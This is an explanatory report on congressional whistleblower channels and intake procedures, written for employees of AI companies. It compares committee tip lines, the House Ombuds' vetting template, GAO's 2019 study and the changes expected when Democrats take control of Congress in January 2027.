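Other senators also take reports from whistleblowers. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's Democrats have an *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure Form*, and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican in the caucus, lists an email address for them on his office's *Whistleblowers* page. But no other senator combines Grassley's experience, his record of pursuing cases for years and his current power as a chair.

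Grassley is about to lose the Judiciary Committee chair. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is likely to lead the committee from January, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Whitehouse sponsored the whistleblower resolution in 2025, but he was not on the 2023 caucus list. Yemi (2026) reports in *Trump DOJ's worst nightmare is about to take the Senate gavel* that his main target will be the Justice Department. Grassley can still receive reports and write letters, but he will have less power to make anyone respond.

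Even as chair, he generally needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. Jenner & Block says the Senate exceptions are the Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose chairs can issue subpoenas alone after notifying the ranking member. The committees may change these rules in January. Under the current rules, a source who needs a subpoena quickly would do better to approach either of those chairs than Grassley or Whitehouse.

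Grassley is 93, and his term runs until January 2029. His spokesperson said after the election that he would serve it out (Sivak, 2026, *Grassley won't retire early after Democrat wins Iowa governorship*). Wyden can keep the caucus going after that, but it has no investigators or case files to pass on. Grassley relies largely on his staff to know how to handle a source, and many of them may lose their committee jobs well before he retires. A whistleblower now working with his Judiciary staff may want to ask who will hold her documents in January and whether she can still reach the same person.

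## Committee and member tip lines open to private-sector employees

No office in Congress appears to have opened a tip line specifically for employees of AI companies. Committees and their leaders run at least 20 general tip lines, which take reports by web form, telephone, email or Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Most are meant for reports of waste and fraud in government. A few are also meant for reports about companies, but some of these belong to committees that don't deal with AI.

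House Democrats have the most tip lines. *Whistleblower Tools*, a page from the Democrats' House Litigation Task Force, directs general complaints to the party's staff on the Oversight Committee. It also links to the tip lines of ten other committees, including Energy and Commerce, Science, Financial Services, and Education and Workforce. It has no link for the Judiciary or Homeland Security committees, which both claim jurisdiction over part of AI.

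### The House Oversight Democrats' tip line

House Oversight Committee Democrats have one of the most detailed of these pages, *Report Potential Wrongdoing*, which is also one of the few to mention companies. They ask for knowledge of "corporate or government corruption and abuses of power", along with information about Jeffrey Epstein, the mass firing of federal employees and misuse of taxpayers' money, but do not mention AI. An engineer whose company lied about a safety test could reasonably call that corporate corruption, but a report that her managers had honestly misjudged a risk would fit the description less well.

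A source can fill in a web form or message a Signal number. The form has sections on the source's job, lawyer and tip, and on "other offices", presumably those the source has already contacted. Sources may stay anonymous, and the staff promise to use any contact details only for follow-up.

The page tells sources not to use an employer's device or Wi-Fi, not to write during working hours and not to send classified material. It suggests consulting a lawyer experienced in whistleblower cases, and recommends Signal as the most secure method, with messages set to disappear after a week. An engineer whose messages will disappear should keep her own record of what she sent and when, because she may later need to prove that she contacted Congress before her employer punished her. The page has no advice on trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements, which are a more likely problem for her than classified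 material.

Submissions go only to the Democratic staff, who promise not to share them with the Republicans. This limits how many people know about the source. But Republicans chair the committee until January, so the staff who could now obtain a subpoena would not see the source's evidence.

### Other House channels

The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority has a much shorter form, *Blow the Whistle*, with no warnings. It asks for an "Agency / Organization", so a company's name would fit. Sources can leave out their names but must give an email address and a telephone number.

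The Energy and Commerce Committee has the strongest claim to jurisdiction over AI products of any House committee, and its Democrats list a whistleblower tip line in their website's menu. The Science Committee's Democrats have one named "Science & Tech Whistleblower", the closest match by name to what an AI engineer needs. Anyone can also call a committee's main number and ask for the oversight staff, which is a simple way to reach the Republican majorities on both committees.

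Both parties on the House Education and Workforce Committee have whistleblower pages. The Democrats' page, *Oversight*, gives an email address and a telephone number. Staff check the inbox every business day and try to reply within one business day, a rare promise in Congress. They mention private-sector whistleblower laws and accept anonymous reports, but warn that anonymity may limit their response. They also say that the committee cannot sue anyone and covers only education, labour and some health and child nutrition matters. Its interest in AI falls within those subjects. POPVOX, which tracks committee business, lists a June 2026 hearing on higher education and AI. The committee may be more useful to an employee whose company has punished her for speaking than to one who wants somebody to examine test results.

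The majority on the House Financial Services Committee asks for reports of wasted taxpayer money and agency misconduct, so few reports about an AI company would fit. The committee's Democrats have their own page.

Some individual members run tip lines too. Rep. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, has a *Whistleblower Tipline* that is mainly for problems in federally funded programmes, although it also lists a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" among the things people may report. Tonko promises that his staff will ask before sharing information outside the office and will let sources correct what they have sent. He also links to the Democratic tip lines on Science, Oversight, and Energy and Commerce, so an engineer in his district could use his page to find them. However, he bases his promise of confidentiality on Clause 21, which may not cover that engineer. Rep. Tim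 Walberg, the Republican chair of Education and Workforce, has a whistleblower form on his own website, where his office mentions private-sector laws and advises sources to consult a lawyer or a support organisation first.

### Senate channels

The Senate Commerce Committee has a strong claim to jurisdiction over AI and has held a hearing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The committee's *Whistleblower* page gives separate email addresses for the chairman, Ted Cruz, and the ranking member, Maria Cantwell. It says the staff have experience with whistleblowers and will keep sources' identities confidential unless they ask otherwise.

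The same page could mislead an AI company employee. It invites people to email the senators "to make a protected disclosure", but the two laws it names protect government employees. An engineer at a private company could send the email the page describes and have no protection from dismissal. The page doesn't suggest consulting a lawyer.

The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI), part of the Homeland Security Committee, has long investigated companies as well as government. The committee's *Subcommittees* page from 2012 listed "corporate misconduct" in PSI's mandate. PSI's chair can issue subpoenas alone, which makes the subcommittee a valuable channel for tips about evidence a company is hiding. But the page of its chair, Ron Johnson, gives only an email address and doesn't describe the tips he wants or how his staff treat sources.

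Democrats on the full Senate Homeland Security Committee have an anonymous form with two long sections. The first required question after the subject line is which agency the complaint concerns. The form also has fields for contractors, so an engineer could use it if her company had supplied the model to the government. The last question is what result the person wants, which is useful for any source to decide before writing.

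The Judiciary Committee's chair, Grassley, takes reports through his own office. The HELP Committee, which has the AI Whistleblower Protection Act before it, does not appear to advertise a general whistleblower channel. *Republican Staff of the Banking Committee Publicize Whistleblower Resource*, from Senate Banking Committee Republicans, gives an email address and a telephone number, but only for reporting misconduct "within the federal government".

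Jeff Merkley of Oregon, the Budget Committee's ranking member, has a tip form that is one of the clearest invitations to company insiders. It asks for information on waste, fraud and abuse in the "public and private sectors", but the Budget Committee has little to do with AI.

The table compares the main channels. A dash marks a point that remains unconfirmed.

| Channel | Private-sector reports | Means | Anonymity | Warnings | Claim to AI |
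|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Oversight, Republicans | Possible | Form | Name optional; email and telephone compulsory | None | Can investigate any subject |
| House Oversight, Democrats | Yes | Form, Signal | Yes | Work devices, classified material, lawyer | Can investigate any subject |
| House Energy and Commerce, Democrats | – | Web tip line | – | – | Strong (consumer protection, technology) |
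| House Science, Democrats | – | Web tip line | – | – | Strong (research, standards) |
| House Financial Services, Republicans | Mainly agencies | Form | – | Risk of retaliation | AI in finance |
| House Education and Workforce, Democrats | Yes | Email, telephone | Yes | Work devices, lawyer, limits of committee | AI at work and in education |
| Senate Judiciary, Grassley | Form is for agencies, but office handles company cases | Form, telephone | Form needs an email address | – | Partial |
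| Senate Commerce, both parties | Possible | Separate emails | Confidentiality only | None | Strong |
| PSI, Johnson | Scope unstated | Email | Unstated | None | Through corporate misconduct |
| Senate Homeland Security, Democrats | Contractors | Form | Yes | Staff cannot act as lawyers | Partial |
| Senate HELP | No channel apparent | – | – | – | Employment law |
| Senate Banking, Republicans | No | Email, telephone | Asks for contact details | None | AI in finance |

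### Finding a committee with the Ombuds' tool

The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that House Rule X lists each committee's subjects in broad terms, so several committees can claim the same subject. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Committee Jurisdiction Tool* is meant to help people choose a committee by narrowing down a series of options to get a menu of House committees. A committee can appear on the menu because it has jurisdiction over the applicable whistleblower law or because Rule X assigns it the subject.

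An engineer with logs showing that her company switched off a safety monitor before releasing a model would find no AI whistleblower law to select in the tool. The tool takes its laws from the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, which matched each law to committees by looking up the committee reports on it. That method tends to direct people to the committee that handled a bill, perhaps decades ago, rather than the one that best understands the industry now. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act should lead her to Financial Services and the Occupational Safety and Health Act to Education and Workforce, but neither committee is an obvious place to send monitoring logs.

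For a private-sector employee who relies on no particular law, the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' closest match is its page on free speech, *First Amendment Whistleblowing*. The page is written for public employees, but she can still use it to find a committee. It names one, Oversight, because Oversight may investigate "any matter" that belongs to another standing committee. It also notes that many other committees may have jurisdiction, depending on the subject.

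Rule X makes Energy and Commerce responsible for consumer protection, which according to the Congressional Research Service includes road vehicle safety. A dangerous flaw in a chatbot sold to the public would also fall under consumer protection. The Science Committee covers research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on AI testing. A sensible shortlist for the monitoring logs would therefore be Energy and Commerce, Science and Oversight.

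The tool leaves out all subcommittees and a few full committees, such as Appropriations. It also covers only the House, so it never suggests Senate Commerce or PSI.

These claims to AI may change, because each time the House refers an AI bill to a committee, it sets a precedent for later bills of the same type and can strengthen that committee's position. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act became law, the tool would presumably list whichever House committee had handled it. That could well be the employment committee, since the Senate sent its version to HELP.

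### What a minority tip line can lead to

Minority staff lack subpoena power, but they can interview a source and use her evidence in letters, published findings and questions at hearings. For example, Senate Judiciary Democrats pursued former Justice Department lawyer Erez Reuveni's complaint against Emil Bove. *Senate Judiciary Democrats Investigate the Justice, Defense, And Homeland Security Departments*, from Senator Dick Durbin's office, describes their letter to the three departments, which had no legal duty to produce what the senators wanted.

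A committee chair can offer a company insider more than other members can. *Senate Whistleblower Report Details Aviation Safety Concerns* (Schweller, 2021) describes a report that the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Cantwell, published in December 2021 on safety allegations from seven aerospace industry whistleblowers. The report is a close precedent for what several AI engineers might want, because it made technical warnings from inside an industry public. However, the committee could press an existing aviation safety regulator to act, and AI has no equivalent regulator.

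Some sources report to both parties. In June 2025, lawyers for a former government attorney emailed one letter to both Grassley and Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's chair and ranking member (Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Disclosure to the Department of Justice Office of Inspector General* (2025)). This gives the evidence to the staff with the most power and to the staff who may be more willing to use it. But more people then know about the source, and the two rival staffs may handle her information differently.

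A company also has a reason to answer a ranking member, who may become chair after the next election, which is a month away.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, taking at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Chuck Schumer has named the team that will lead the Senate majority (Stanton, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026). All ten panels covered here should pass from Republican to Democratic chairs when the new Congress begins on 3 January.

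| Panel | Chair now | Democrat in line |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | James Comer | Robert Garcia |
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie | Frank Pallone |
| House Science | Brian Babin | Zoe Lofgren |
| House Financial Services | French Hill | Maxine Waters |
| House Education and Workforce | Tim Walberg | Bobby Scott |
| Senate Judiciary | Chuck Grassley | Sheldon Whitehouse |
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell |
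| PSI | Ron Johnson | Richard Blumenthal |
| Senate HELP | Bill Cassidy | Bernie Sanders |
| Senate Banking | Tim Scott | Elizabeth Warren |

Some of these names are more certain than others. Garcia's staff already call him the incoming chairman. Lofgren has said she will seek the Science chair, and CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026) includes Warren. Whitehouse is the likely choice for Judiciary. The others are their panels' current ranking members, who usually become chair when their party wins a majority, but the party could choose someone else.

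House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026) lists Garcia's priorities as the Trump family, corporate corruption, abuses by immigration authorities and the Epstein files. An AI safety report would have to compete with these for attention. Lofgren has shown more interest in the subject. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), she called for "responsible regulations for AI" and said the investigations her side had pursued in the minority would continue.

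An engineer who writes to a Democratic tip line in December will therefore reach staff who should soon work for a chair. Republican staff may have only weeks left to use the chair's powers. The majority on a House committee usually gets about two-thirds of the staff budget, so many Republican investigators will have to find other jobs, and a source may lose the one person who understood her documents.

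The web addresses can also pass from one party's staff to the other's. A committee's main site normally belongs to the majority, and the minority has a separate one. In December 2020, when Democrats controlled the House, the main Energy and Commerce site listed the name and address of its Democratic staff. In January, a bookmark for the Oversight Committee's Republican form could lead to a form that Democrats read. The Republican addresses for Senate Commerce and Banking include the party's name, so they are more likely to stay with the same staff.

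Addresses that belong to one senator also go out of date when the senator changes them or leaves office. In December 2020 the Senate Homeland Security Committee's whistleblower page listed an address for Johnson that differs from the one he uses now. Gary Peters, whose staff run the committee's Democratic form, leaves the Senate in January. Anyone who has sent evidence through the form should ask his staff now who will take it over. A new source should check any address on the office's website the day she uses it, and ask whose staff read the inbox.

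House rules make committee records the property of the House, give members access to them, and keep them separate from the records of the chair's own office. In the Senate, who keeps a report may depend on where the source sent it. In 2018, the office of Senator Claire McCaskill, then the ranking member of the Homeland Security Committee, told whistleblowers that her personal office would ordinarily keep some of their information under its own privacy policy. She lost her seat that November. A source who thinks she is writing to a committee may therefore leave her evidence with one senator, and it may not pass to whoever takes that senator's place on the committee.

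### What it would take to open a channel for AI employees

An office could set up a tip line for AI company employees with little work. Any House office can order a standard whistleblower form for its website, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Secure Whistleblower Communications Starter Pack*. The Committee on House Administration Republicans' *Whistleblower Support* shows how an office can adapt such a form to a narrow subject. The committee's staff trained with the Ombuds and built the form with its guidance. The form has tick-boxes for the committee's areas of concern, asks whether staff should communicate through the source's lawyer, and warns about work equipment and classified material.

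Inviting reports about companies has precedent. In 2009 the Republican minority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee used its *Tipline* to ask for information about "private business conduct" as well as government waste. Every field on the form was optional. An AI version would need additions such as questions about which model the report concerns and whether the company has released it, and a warning about trade secrets. It would also need an instruction not to upload logs or test results before speaking to someone about how to send them.

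## From first message to follow-up: how staff take in and check a report

House staff who receive a whistleblower's report can follow a model procedure, but they are not required to. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Case Management Procedures* has 27 steps in four stages: intake, prioritisation, referral and follow-up. Each office fills in details such as its jurisdiction and how soon it will reply, and names a manager to run the process. The member, chair or ranking member makes the key decisions about what the office collects, keeps and uses. The procedure covers sources in both private companies and government.

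An engineer at an AI company can read most of this material before she writes to anyone. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Guidance Documents & Templates* page limits the training manual and a set of suggested phrases to House staff, but the template, a checklist and a workflow chart are public. From these, she can learn what a careful office would ask her and notice if an office skips a step.

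### Warnings before any facts

Under the template, staff warn the source before they collect any information. They explain that some laws protect communication with Congress, but that staff cannot give legal advice. They mention the risk of retaliation and suggest that she consult an experienced lawyer. They also tell her which subjects the office covers and that she has a right to confidentiality under House rules. They ask her not to use her employer's equipment or send classified material through insecure channels.

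The last of these could mislead an AI company employee. Clause 21 may not cover her, so a caseworker who recites the standard line about confidentiality may be promising protection that the rule doesn't provide.

A source may email an office from her work laptop before staff can warn her not to. The template therefore lets offices put the warnings on a web form, and the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Online Intake Form* places them above the first question. The form gives the source up to 3,000 words to describe what happened, who did it, where and when. She can leave out her name, but the form warns that this may limit the office's ability to respond.

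The form also tells people not to submit classified information "or other information barred from release", but it doesn't define the second category. An engineer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement might reasonably wonder whether that category includes everything she knows about her employer's models, and she should ask a lawyer before she fills in the box.

Staff should then tell the source how the office works and when she can expect an answer. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* advises against promising any action or date unless the office is sure it can deliver. This matters more than a busy caseworker may realize, because a source at a private company may delay going to a regulator or a lawyer while she waits.

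### The first questions

The template has five questions for the first conversation. Staff ask for the source's contact details outside work, her employer and employment status, and a summary of the disclosure. They also ask whether she has reported it elsewhere and what she hopes to achieve by working with the office.

A whistleblower's employer and status help staff work out which whistleblower law might apply, if any. If she has already reported the problem elsewhere, another committee or an agency may be looking into it. Her goals affect almost everything staff do next. An engineer who wants Congress to question her company before it releases a model needs a committee that will act quickly, while one who wants her job back needs an employment lawyer more than a hearing.

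The checklist adds harder questions, including how she obtained the information, whether any law limits its release and whether colleagues could support her account. Staff should also ask whether she has a lawyer and, if so, whether she would prefer them to communicate through the lawyer.

### Why staff should refuse documents at first

At this stage, the template advises staff not to accept documentary evidence. This may surprise an engineer who considers her logs the most important part of her report.

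The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers* (2025) advises staff to ask a source first for a summary of the problem and how she learned of it, and then to discuss how they could safely obtain evidence. They may be able to confirm the allegation in a way that doesn't point to her. This matters because her employer may accuse her of stealing its documents, which could lead to a criminal case, or may sue her for defamation. Even a hopeless lawsuit can do great damage to her career. The congressional office is also at risk, because its staff could be called as witnesses or required to hand over records.

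In an earlier version of its workflow chart, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds told staff not to accept documents until they felt sure they could do so safely. In the current version, it tells them to wait until their office needs the documents and to plan for secure sharing. The newer wording is better, because an office that can securely receive ten thousand lines of logs may still have no use for them.

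Senate staff don't have to follow House guidance, and Grassley's staff asked for materials when they looked into the complaints against Emil Bove in 2025. Grassley said that lawyers for one whistleblower did not hand over all the requested materials in time (Goodman, Mustian and Tucker, 2025, *There are a lot of people concerned he’s not the same old*), and he went ahead with the hearing. A source who takes the House advice literally and holds everything back could therefore look uncooperative to an office with a deadline.

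She can prepare for both kinds of office by listing the records without copying them. The list could give each log's date, the system that produced it, where the company stores it and roughly how many people can open it. Staff could then say what they need, and her lawyer could advise her whether and how she may provide it.

### Agreeing on ground rules

Intake ends with an agreement about how the office may use what it learns. Staff ask whether the source wants to stay confidential or speak publicly, give her the office's confidentiality policy and its limits, and discuss any restrictions she wants to place on the information.

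Those boundaries can be quite fine. Suppose a company switched off a safety monitor for 11 hours and only four people have seen the log. The engineer might let staff say that the monitor was off before the release but not for how long, because that detail would narrow the search for the source to those four people. A caseworker is unlikely to see that distinction unless the engineer points it out.

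The template returns to these rules near its end. Before the office acts on the information, staff should ask the whistleblower's permission to share anything outside the office that could identify her. They should also let her discuss or review what they plan to send or publish, so that she can correct mistakes and catch details that would expose her.

### The five priority questions

An office cannot pursue everything, so the template lists five questions for deciding what to look into. GAO had proposed a similar set for federal whistleblowers in its 2019 study. The table compares the two sets.

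| House template | GAO, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Is it a whistleblowing matter, or did whistleblowing trigger the retaliation? | No equivalent |
| Is it within the office's jurisdiction and priorities? | Does it relate to the leadership's priorities? |
| Is it urgent, such as a national security threat or a danger to public health? | Is it urgent, or a danger to public health or safety? |
| Does it concern systemic breakdowns in the public or private sector? | Is it a government-wide issue, or about oversight of the executive branch? |
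| Is the source a constituent (where this applies)? | Asked at other stages |

None of the House questions requires anyone to have broken a law. This is probably the procedure's most helpful feature for AI employees, since much of what worries them is not illegal. A company that releases a model after cutting its safety tests short may have committed no offence, but staff could still treat this as an urgent danger or a systemic breakdown. The words "or private" in the fourth question also allow for problems across the AI industry, which GAO's version would have left out.

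The first question could still cause trouble because the template doesn't define a whistleblowing matter. A caseworker who looks for a definition in the statutes will find laws that mostly concern government employees or particular kinds of corporate wrongdoing. If she decides that a lawful but dangerous practice is not whistleblowing, she may never get to the question about danger.

The template also doesn't weight its questions. An office can agree that a report describes an urgent danger and still decline it because its member has other priorities, which the template leaves each office to fill in. Before writing, an engineer should therefore look at what the member has said about AI, and connect her report to it in the opening lines. A senator who has spent a year on children's safety online will see the point of a report about a chatbot's failures with teenagers sooner than that of a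 report about a flaw in a training method.

Once the office has decided how to proceed, staff record the decision and tell the source. If the office declines the report, staff should still send guidance and suggest other places to take it.

### Checking whether a report is true

The template has no separate step for vetting. The vetting methods appear in the checklist and in the *Whistleblower Case Management Intake Workflow*, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' one-page chart for staff.

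In the chart, staff first ask whether a report is within their jurisdiction and could be a priority. If the answer is no, they refer the source elsewhere and close the file. They investigate further only if the answer is "potentially." An office may therefore turn away a true and serious report without checking any of it. An engineer who is politely refused has learned nothing about the strength of her evidence and should try another office.

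Staff start vetting a report by asking the source to write a timeline of events and a summary of the evidence, tasks the Ombuds used to call "homework assignments". They can compare the dates in the timeline with the company's public announcements, and look for gaps or for events in an order that makes no sense. The timeline also gives them a record that contains none of the company's own files.

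They then ask how she got the evidence. "I opened the log on Tuesday and the monitor was off" is much stronger than "someone on the team told me they turn it off before launches", though the second statement may be true and worth pursuing. If she distinguishes what she saw from what she was told without being asked, she saves the staff an awkward conversation, and they will be more inclined to believe the rest of her account.

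Staff next look for corroborating witnesses. Public Citizen's *2018 Whistleblower Summit* reports that Krista Boyd, then general counsel to the Democratic minority on the House Oversight Committee, said on a panel that having more than one whistleblower helps show that a problem is systemic. But every colleague whom staff approach will know that somebody has talked to Congress. The engineer can judge better than staff which colleagues to trust, so she should suggest the names.

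The chart also directs staff to existing investigations, such as reports by inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal agencies. A private AI company has no inspector general. If it supplies a model to an agency, that agency's inspector general may have looked at the contract, but staff will find no official report on most of what happens inside an AI developer.

Staff can ask third parties questions if the source consents. For safety logs, the obvious choice would be an outside specialist. Consent matters here because a specialist may well know people at the company, and may recognise the project from a description that looks anonymous to a congressional lawyer.

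The office can also go to the employer. The chart's possible next steps include requesting a briefing and sending an oversight letter that demands documents. This has a big advantage over taking files from the source, because the company produces the records itself and cannot accuse her of stealing them. The company must also commit to an account of what happened, which staff can compare with hers.

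If staff ask for a specific log by date, the company will realize they have a source and may work out who it is. If the request is vague, the company can choose what to send. Staff can better protect the source by including the log in a broader request, such as one for all monitoring records from the month before each of the last three releases. Whether the company answers depends on who is asking, since only an office with access to subpoena power can compel it to.

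The procedure can also be circular. Staff may need documents to decide whether a technical allegation deserves an oversight letter, but may need the letter to get the documents. A clear timeline and two witnesses could be enough to justify a letter about unpaid overtime, but it is less clear that they would be enough for a claim about how a model behaved in testing.

Checking reports takes time. Grassley complained in his 2025 speech that fabricated allegations during the Kavanaugh nomination had diverted his investigators from other whistleblowers for weeks. He said senators questioned Kavanaugh under oath using information from one witness who later admitted lying. His experience helps explain why investigators may seem distant even towards a truthful source.

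### Referral and closing a case

Staff who cannot help, or cannot help alone, should give the source a list of other places to take her report, with the risks and benefits of each. They also ask whether anything has changed since the first conversation, such as whether she has lost her job or contacted another committee.

The template recommends that the source approach these places herself, ideally after consulting a lawyer. This is more work for her, but it lets her control who knows her name. If the office makes the referral, it must have her consent.

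The usual referrals suit government employees. GAO's list included the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates federal employees' complaints, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals. Neither can help an engineer at a private company. An inspector general may help if her employer has a federal contract, but the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Committee Starter Pack* warns that inspectors general generally have no duty to investigate a disclosure or to tell the source what became of it. For most AI employees, a referral to another committee or an outside support organisation will be more useful.

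An office also has wide discretion to close a case. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Closing Whistleblower Cases* mentions lack of capacity or jurisdiction as reasons for closing one early. Other offices have worked with the same whistleblower for years. The Ombuds advises staff to talk to the source in more depth before they decide, because a first message often leaves out the context that would make the matter a priority.

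When the office closes a case, it should write to the source to explain why, summarise what it did and say whether she may get in touch again. The letter could spare her from repeating the whole story to the next office, and it may help her show later that she was in contact with Congress.

Papers that a whistleblower gives to a House member's personal office belong to that member, who decides how long to keep them. When the office closes, the Ombuds advises its staff to destroy whistleblower records securely, or to return them to the whistleblower if they can do so safely. Committee files belong to the House and go to its Clerk at the end of each Congress, and then to the National Archives.

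The offices of departing House members will close when the current Congress ends in January 2027. An engineer who has sent material to a departing member has a few weeks to ask for it back or agree to its transfer. If she does neither, the office may destroy the only copy of her timeline that anyone in Congress has read.

### Using what the source knows

When an office takes up a report, the template gives the source one named contact and a date by which to expect an update. Staff should update her by that date even if they have decided not to act. They should also check on her from time to time, since an employer may wait months before retaliating.

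Under the template, staff can then treat her as an adviser and ask which documents to request, what the technical terms mean, who else to interview and what questions a member should ask at a hearing. In an AI case, this advice may be more useful than the original tip. A committee lawyer who asks a company for "all safety evaluations" might receive a polished summary. An engineer could give the lawyer the test suite's internal name and explain that the team ran it twice and that the committee should request the first run.

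Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, gave similar advice at the 2018 summit. He told whistleblowers to prepare a fact sheet of one or two pages and a timeline, and to practise a summary of two or three minutes. He advised them to explain any jargon, describe the consequences for the public and leave their own mistreatment until later. They should also tell staff which excuses to expect and how to answer them. Devine suggested that whistleblowers be ready to prove everything but let staff decide which documents they need to see, which fits the House procedure well.

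The office may then open an investigation, ask another body to investigate, or seek a change in the law. It can also send the employer a letter warning that retaliation against a congressional witness is illegal. This makes sense only if the employer already knows who the source is or is about to find out, because a letter sent too early would confirm any suspicion the employer had.

The Senate Commerce Committee used technical sources over a long period in its work on aviation. In April 2019, weeks after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, its staff began hearing from whistleblowers about aviation safety. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, told the staff to open an investigation, which went on to cover Boeing, two airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

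After control of the Senate changed, Maria Cantwell's Democratic staff continued the work and published the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). Its seven sources included people with engineering experience at Boeing and General Electric and technical experience at the FAA. According to a passage reproduced by the International Federation of Airworthiness, staff interviewed them several times over a few months, and all seven agreed to let the committee name them.

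This is close to what the House template recommends, although it happened in the Senate, and it shows how much staff time a technical case needs. The whistleblowers whose reports prompted Wicker's investigation came forward after two aircraft had crashed, when nobody doubted the subject's importance. An AI engineer who writes before any accident would be asking staff for the same months of interviews with much less to justify them.

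### GAO's 2019 study

The four stages of the House template match those in GAO's study, the main outside work on the subject. GAO carried out the study between July 2018 and May 2019 at the request of a House spending committee.

GAO interviewed staff from three oversight committee offices and from the office of one member of the House Whistleblower Protection Caucus. It also spoke to two federal bodies that deal with whistleblowers and to three advocacy groups. GAO used a program to search congressional websites for terms such as "whistleblower hotline", and analysts checked the pages it found. GAO also reviewed research published between January 2008 and August 2018, drew up a list of practices, and asked current and former congressional staff to comment on it.

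The study found that offices differed considerably. Oversight committees and some other committees and members gave whistleblowers a specific address or form. Some forms allowed anonymous reports, while others only promised confidentiality. The House Oversight Committee had its own training, with written guidance on what to ask and how to choose between cases. On another committee, new staff learned by watching experienced colleagues. The bodies that support all congressional offices told GAO that they provided no training or policies on whistleblowers for staff in general.

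Offices also helped one another. House Oversight staff said members' offices often consulted them about constituents' disclosures. Senate oversight staff described working on a case jointly with another committee that had jurisdiction over the agency concerned. An AI employee who starts with her local representative may therefore reach more experienced investigators, if she agrees and the caseworker thinks to consult them.

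Every staff member GAO interviewed stressed the value of talking to whistleblowers by phone or in person. Oversight staff said a call could help them judge how credible the information was, how serious the problem was and whether Congress could do anything about it. A source who stays anonymous and only fills in web forms gives up that chance to persuade them.

GAO proposed that each office write down its procedures, limit access to people who need it, keep a secure record of every case and set clear priorities. It also proposed that staff tell whistleblowers what the office can do and ask permission before sharing anything. The House template includes nearly all of this but omits the useful idea that an office should regularly review how well its procedure is working. The template is also stricter about evidence than GAO, whose list of first questions included "Do you have any documentation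 to submit?"

The GAO study covered federal employees, contractors and grant recipients, so its findings do not concern people at private companies, including AI companies, that receive no federal money. GAO also did not assess how far offices already applied the practices it proposed, so the study is good evidence of what experienced staff recommend but much weaker evidence of what the average office does.

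### What offices do in practice

Nobody appears to have measured how often House offices follow the template, but their public web pages offer a little evidence. The House Oversight Democrats' form and Paul Tonko's page follow parts of it, while the House Oversight Republicans' form has no warnings. The Republican staff may give the warnings in a first call, but by then the source has already submitted her story, possibly from a company laptop.

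The number of reports Congress receives is also uncertain. GAO found no data for Congress as a whole. One office told GAO it could receive hundreds of disclosures a year, and oversight staff said the number rose when an investigation was in the news. Grassley's office receives far more. Goodman and colleagues at the Associated Press reported in mid-December 2025 that the office's online portal had received more than 5,300 complaints that year, about the same as in earlier years.

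That is about 15 a day. If one person spent ten minutes reading each complaint, the reading alone would take about 22 working weeks. Grassley's office has not published how many complaints it pursued. Most messages to the office probably get only a brief reading, so an engineer should make the danger clear from the first paragraph.

House staff have told the Ombuds about difficulties beyond recognising a whistleblower's message. Devine and colleagues report that respondents to the 2025 survey asked for help with lawyers who represent whistleblowers, with people who resist the office's process, and with the limits on the advice staff can give. These are basic parts of the procedure, so the requests suggest that some staff are still unsure how to apply it. However, one legislative assistant said that the Ombuds had reviewed an email before it went to a whistleblower, which is the kind of care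 the template is meant to encourage.

House staff downloaded nearly 2,600 documents from the Ombuds' internal library in 2025. The model intake form and a sample email to a whistleblower were among the most popular. Downloads suggest interest, but staff may not have used what they saved.

The best-documented complaints about vetting concern Grassley's office. *Grassley defends whistleblower protections from FBI employee accounts of wrongful termination* (Watson, 2026) describes a *New York Times Magazine* article in which four people, mostly former FBI employees, said the bureau had acted against them after Grassley's office published unverified whistleblower complaints.

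Senator Grassley's office released emails in which FBI agents argued over whether a report about election interference was credible. One email wrongly named Tonya Ugoretz, the FBI's head of intelligence, as the official who had ordered the report's withdrawal. The FBI removed her from her post. She said a review had found no misconduct, but the bureau offered her only lower-level jobs and she resigned. In another case, Grassley sent a letter containing allegations from unnamed whistleblowers against an agent, Walter Giardina, and the FBI fired him two months later. Giardina said he had never had access to the file he was alleged to have corroborated.

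Grassley replied that the *Times* was wrong in many instances, that the FBI makes its own personnel decisions, and that he publishes information so people can see how the government spends their taxes. Whoever is right about the rest, the Ugoretz emails show a weakness in relying on documents, because the email was real but its statement about her was false. An internal message at an AI company saying that a particular manager switched off a monitor could also be authentic but wrong, so staff would need to check it against the system's records before naming anyone.

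### Whether treatment still varies by office

Soon after GAO's study came out, Joseph Orr of the National Whistleblower Center wrote in *Help Congress help whistleblowers* that each member's office may have different procedures and training, and that some may fail to keep a source's identity confidential even when they are doing their best to help. He thought whistleblowers were too likely to get no help.

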